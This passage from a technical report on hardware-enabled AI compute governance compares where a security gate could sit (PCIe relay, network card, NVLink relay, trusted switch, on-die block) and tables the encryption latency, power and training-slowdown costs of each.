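This relay would see the commands that the host sends to the GPU. Petrie and Aarne suggest these commands could help identify a workload, provided the inspector trusts the GPU to carry them out. The relay could probably also read the GPU's memory directly, though they warn that a sophisticated attacker might forge the replies. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode would defeat both methods, since it encrypts the commands and blocks other devices from accessing the GPU's memory.

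In an NVL72, the host's commands travel over chip-to-chip NVLink, so much less traffic would pass through a PCIe relay. That makes the network card itself the simpler place to put the processor.

### The network card

NVIDIA's current network card, ConnectX-8, runs at 800 Gb/s, or 100 GB/s each way, which is a ninth of what a Blackwell GPU can send over NVLink. Many racks have less. Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides 28.8 Tb/s for the 72 GPUs of an NVL72, according to *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025). That is 400 Gb/s per GPU, or one-eighteenth of NVLink's bandwidth. AWS's newer eight-GPU machines have 6.4 Tb/s, or 800 Gb/s per GPU, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*.

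The card is also starting to carry PCIe traffic inside the server. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) describes a chip with a built-in 48-lane PCIe Gen6 switch. In NVIDIA's GB300 systems, GPUs and drives connect through this switch. A security processor inside such a chip could therefore gate a GPU's PCIe traffic as well as its network traffic, with no separate relay.

Petrie and Aarne favour this position partly because operators can swap the card, as Amazon already does in its NVL72 systems. Other cards have many of the parts that a gate needs. According to Broadcom's slides (2026), its 800 Gb/s Thor Ultra has access-control lists, meters and traffic sampling. These could filter connections, cap bandwidth and pick out packets to inspect. The card can also prove to a remote party which firmware it is running, but it lacks a guarantee processor that rival governments have audited.

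Reprogramming an existing card would be quicker than replacing it, but the card accepts only firmware that its maker has signed. ConnectX-8 has sixteen small processor cores for tasks such as congestion control, which sets how fast the card sends to each destination. With NVIDIA's help, the same cores could probably enforce a bandwidth limit.

Blocking is also easier on a network card than on PCIe or NVLink. Clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the cards copy data between machines without involving the machines' main processors. RDMA over Ethernet allows for lost packets, and the sending card keeps a copy of each packet until the receiver confirms its arrival. The cards also keep a table of open connections. A security processor that controlled this table could refuse a forbidden connection before any data moves, and an error on one connection wouldn't take the GPU offline.

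### What encryption costs on a network card

Vendors say their newest cards encrypt at full speed. Burstein lists "line rate network encryption" for ConnectX-8, and Broadcom makes the same claim for Thor Ultra. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 datasheet (2025) lists support for IPsec, MACsec and PSP. All three were designed for Ethernet or internet traffic, so an InfiniBand cluster may not get the same speed.

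Measurements of older cards are less favourable. BlueField-2, a 100 Gb/s NVIDIA card, reached nearly 86 Gb/s when it encrypted RDMA traffic over Ethernet with IPsec, but only about 16 Gb/s in a test on InfiniBand. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* warns that bandwidth may be limited when BlueField-2 or ConnectX-6 Dx cards use IPsec at 100 Gb/s or more. For BlueField-3, there is little public evidence beyond a forum post, *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*, by a user who saw bandwidth and latency get much worse but may have set the card up incorrectly.

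The limit seems to come from particular products, because an FPGA can encrypt 100 Gb/s without losing throughput. In *RoCE BALBOA*, Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) built an open-source RDMA card with an AES engine on its data path, and it encrypted at full speed. They report an added delay of ten clock cycles or 25 ns, although ten cycles at the design's 250 MHz clock would take 40 ns. Sixteen cores of a server processor encrypted at most 3.6 GB/s, less than a third of the link's speed.

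Their engine does less than a real gate would, because it uses AES in its simplest mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and produces no authentication tag. Even so, it uses 5% of a large FPGA, more than the entire network stack. At 800 Gb/s, the same design would need about 40% of the FPGA. The 96 ns that Liao and colleagues reported for full AES-GCM on an FPGA is a better guide to a prototype's delay.

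Heer and colleagues also tested a small neural network that inspected a copy of each incoming packet for hidden programs while the card processed the headers. Inspection took 44 ns, less than the header processing, so it added no delay. The network caught 97.8% of packets that consisted entirely of malicious code and 89.4% of those that contained some. The card flags suspicious packets for software to examine. This is the right design for a gate too, because automatic blocking would need a far lower error rate.

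| Device | Encryption | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-8, 800 Gb/s | IPsec, MACsec, PSP | Full speed | Vendor-stated |
| Thor Ultra, 800 Gb/s | PSP | Full speed | Vendor-stated |
| BlueField-2, 100 Gb/s | IPsec over Ethernet | 86 Gb/s | Measured |
| FPGA card, 100 Gb/s (Heer and colleagues) | AES without tags | Full speed, 25 ns added | Measured |
| FPGA card (Liao and colleagues) | AES-GCM | Up to 96 ns added | Prototype and simulation |

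None of these delays should matter much for training. Burstein puts a round trip through the cluster network at 5 to 10 µs. Each direction includes one encryption and one decryption, so even at 96 ns each, they would add about 0.4 µs to the round trip. The training jobs that Bonato and colleagues modelled didn't slow down until network delay reached about 50 µs.

Encryption also makes packets longer. Protocols like PSP add roughly 40 bytes to each packet, which is 1% of a 4 KB packet but 4% of a 1 KB packet. An operator should therefore use large packets.

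No vendor appears to publish how much power the encryption uses, and NVIDIA gives the ConnectX-8's total power draw only in a document for registered customers. Encrypting and authenticating 800 Gb/s in each direction would take 1.2 W at the 0.75 pJ per bit estimated earlier. If packet checks take another 1.6 W, the total is 2.8 W per GPU, or 0.2 kW for a rack of 72.

### How Amazon uses this position

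Amazon's Nitro cards are the best example of a security boundary at the network card. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server in which all network and storage traffic passes through these cards. They connect to the main board over PCIe but have their own processors and firmware, so a customer's software can't control them. According to AWS, the encryption keys are readable only in the cards' own memory, where neither AWS staff nor customers can access them.

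A gate on the network card is of little use if data can leave another way, and Amazon has blocked some of the other routes. A separate security chip sits between the main processor and the server's management controller and intercepts attempts to rewrite the server's firmware. The chip also holds the processor in reset at startup until the main Nitro card has verified that firmware. A flexHEG version would need similar protection for management ports, drives and any second network card.

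AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* states that Nitro hardware encrypts and authenticates traffic between machines with 256-bit keys and "no impact on network performance". AWS gives no measurements to support this claim. The supported machines include the Blackwell models, among them the NVL72. The encryption applies only when both machines are in the same region and on the same or directly connected virtual networks, and the traffic doesn't pass through a device such as a load balancer.

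Amazon has also added policy controls. AWS's *Enforce VPC encryption in transit* describes an "enforce" mode in which customers can't attach equipment that doesn't encrypt unless they create an exception, and a log records whether the hardware encrypted each flow. A treaty inspector would want much the same record. AWS can also update the cards' firmware while customers' jobs keep running. Updating a gate the same way would avoid the restarts that updates might otherwise cause.

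Nitro protects Amazon's customers from each other and from Amazon's staff, but Amazon still designs the cards and signs their firmware, so a foreign government would have to trust Amazon. Petrie and Aarne expect that large cloud companies could replace such systems with a flexHEG version, but at considerable cost, because these companies have built their own network management and encryption around the existing systems.

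### What the network card can't see

The card misses all traffic among an NVL72's 72 GPUs. How much this matters depends on the rule the gate is meant to enforce.

If each GPU sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, one rack can do about 5.6 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, nearly twice what it took to train GPT-3 in 2020. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same rack 44 years, so a developer would have to combine many racks, and the traffic between them would pass through their network cards. The network card is therefore a good place to enforce limits on very large training runs.

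The network card is a poor place to control what a single rack does. An NVL72 has 13.4 TB of high-bandwidth memory, enough for a model with several trillion parameters. An operator could fine-tune or run a forbidden model inside the rack, and only the data and text going in and out would pass through the cards. If the operator also encrypted that text in software, the processor could examine little beyond its volume.

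An inspector would also have to confirm that nobody had attached extra equipment to the NVLink network. An enclosure around the whole rack would help. Petrie and Aarne think that large enclosures are probably quicker to develop than small ones because they depend less on the details of each accelerator. They add that the NVL72 suits large enclosures better than Google's grid-like TPU clusters do, because a failed device in a grid disrupts the routes between the others.

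*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, supports starting outside the chip. They conclude that states could verify rules about data-centre computing within a few years, and one of their schemes depends on installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in existing data centres. But they also assume, as a worst case, that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case even small clusters would need gates, and the rack's private traffic would become a more serious gap.

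### A relay on NVLink

Of the ways to close that gap, a separate relay uses the most power, about 103 W per GPU, and it would still need NVIDIA's help with the unpublished NVLink protocol.

The relay's main attraction is that a company other than NVIDIA could in principle design it, and governments could audit it without seeing the inside of a GPU. But if NVIDIA is willing to cooperate on the protocol, it could put the same functions into its switches, where they would use much less power.

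### A trusted NVLink switch

An NVLink switch already receives and resends every packet that crosses it, so a security processor inside it would need no new transceivers. It would also receive traffic from the whole group of GPUs, while a relay receives only one GPU's traffic.

The larger benefit is that the switch could keep summing data for the GPUs. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne outline, the switch becomes a flexHEG device and does the following:

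1. It decrypts the numbers that arrive from each GPU and checks their tags.
2. It adds them up.
3. It encrypts the result and sends it to the GPUs.

This avoids the loss of in-switch reduction, which could slow training more than the encryption itself.

To do this, each switch chip must hold keys for all 72 GPUs. With one key for each direction, that is 144 keys, or less than 5 KB. Keeping them synchronized is also easier than with direct encryption between GPUs, because each GPU has to prepare only for its eighteen links to the switches rather than for 71 possible partners. By the earlier estimate, each GPU would need about 72 KB of precomputed keystream instead of 5 MB.

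The switch would also have to handle gradients, intermediate results and sometimes the model's parameters as plaintext. If software spreads data evenly over the eighteen chips, an attacker who breaks into one chip sees about one-eighteenth of a large transfer, but a small message might cross a single chip whole. A compromised switch could also return false sums with valid tags, and the GPUs would have no direct way to detect this. They could occasionally repeat a sum without the switch and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

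Decryption and encryption at 0.75 pJ per bit would add 43 W to each switch chip. That is 0.8 kW for the rack, or 11 W per GPU, about a tenth of what relays would use. The two operations would add about 20 ns in the switch and another 20 ns in the two GPUs, plus any time spent waiting for tags.

Operators could replace the switches without replacing the GPUs, because the nine switch trays are separate and Blackwell GPUs can already encrypt NVLink traffic. But NVIDIA would have to design the new chip and change the GPUs' firmware to share keys with it. A cheaper version would leave the traffic unencrypted and rely on a rack-sized enclosure to protect the cables. Hopper's confidential mode also uses trusted switches and unencrypted links, but without the enclosure.

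### A block on the GPU die

A block on the GPU die would read the data before the GPU's transceivers turn it into a serial signal, so it would avoid the 77 W that a relay uses to receive and resend that signal. Its checks would add about 5 ns of latency, or 15 ns with encryption.

This is also the only one of the five places where the processor could monitor everything the GPU sends and receives. The processor is also hard to remove from here, and Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker would struggle to tamper with signals that never leave the chip. Nobody could divert GPUs from the factory before the processor is added, because it is part of the same printed design.

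The drawback is that this approach depends on the chip's designer. NVIDIA would have to make room for the block, connect it to the right circuits and let outsiders audit it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a clearly separated block with an open design, so that auditors wouldn't need to see the plans for the rest of the GPU. They guess that adding it to all leading accelerators would take one to four years, and older chips would stay useful for years after that.

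A firmware update might achieve part of this sooner. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processor cores for management and security. These are much too slow to inspect NVLink traffic, but they might manage the keys for Blackwell's existing encryption circuits and so control which GPUs can communicate. NVIDIA would have to write and sign the update. An attacker with the hardware could try to get past the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment during startup.

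### Overheads beside the thresholds

The next table compares each placement with Petrie and Aarne's thresholds of 1–2%, 5% and 20%. M means measured, V vendor-stated and C calculated. For the NVLink placements, the slowdown comes from the earlier training examples and includes a 5% loss of bandwidth wherever the device encrypts. The capacity column applies only to sites with a fixed power supply. It is based on a 10 kW eight-GPU server for the PCIe relay and a 120 kW rack for the rest. Where power is plentiful, even an NVLink relay could stay within 1–2% if the job didn't use in-switch reduction. The totals exclude the purchase price because the devices don't exist yet.

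| Placement | Added delay per crossing | Added power per GPU | Training slowdown | Capacity lost | Total and threshold met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe relay, inspection only | 30–110 ns (C) | 15 W (C) | under 0.1% (C) | 1.2% (C) | 1.3% (C), meets 1–2% |
| Network card at full speed | 25–96 ns (M, on FPGAs) | 3 W (C) | none (V) to 1% (C) | 0.2% (C) | 0.2–1.2% (C), meets 1–2% |
| Network card that loses 14% of its speed, like BlueField-2 (M) | 25–96 ns (M, on FPGAs) | 3 W (C) | up to 16% (C) | 0.2% (C) | up to 16% (C), meets 20% |
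| NVLink relay, job already uses rings | 100 ns (C) | 103 W (C) | 1.2% (C) | 5.8% (C) | 7% (C), meets 20% |
| NVLink relay, job loses in-switch reduction | 100 ns (C) | 103 W (C) | up to 7% (C) | 5.8% (C) | up to 13% (C), meets 20% |
| Trusted NVLink switch | 40 ns, including both GPUs (C) | 11 W (C) | 0.9% (C) | 0.7% (C) | 1.6% (C), meets 1–2% |
| Block on the die, inspection only | 5 ns (C) | 14 W (C) | under 0.1% (C) | 0.8% (C) | 0.9% (C), meets 1–2% |
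| Block on the die with encryption, job loses in-switch reduction | 15 ns (C) | 25 W (C) | up to 7% (C) | 1.5% (C) | up to 8.5% (C), meets 20% |
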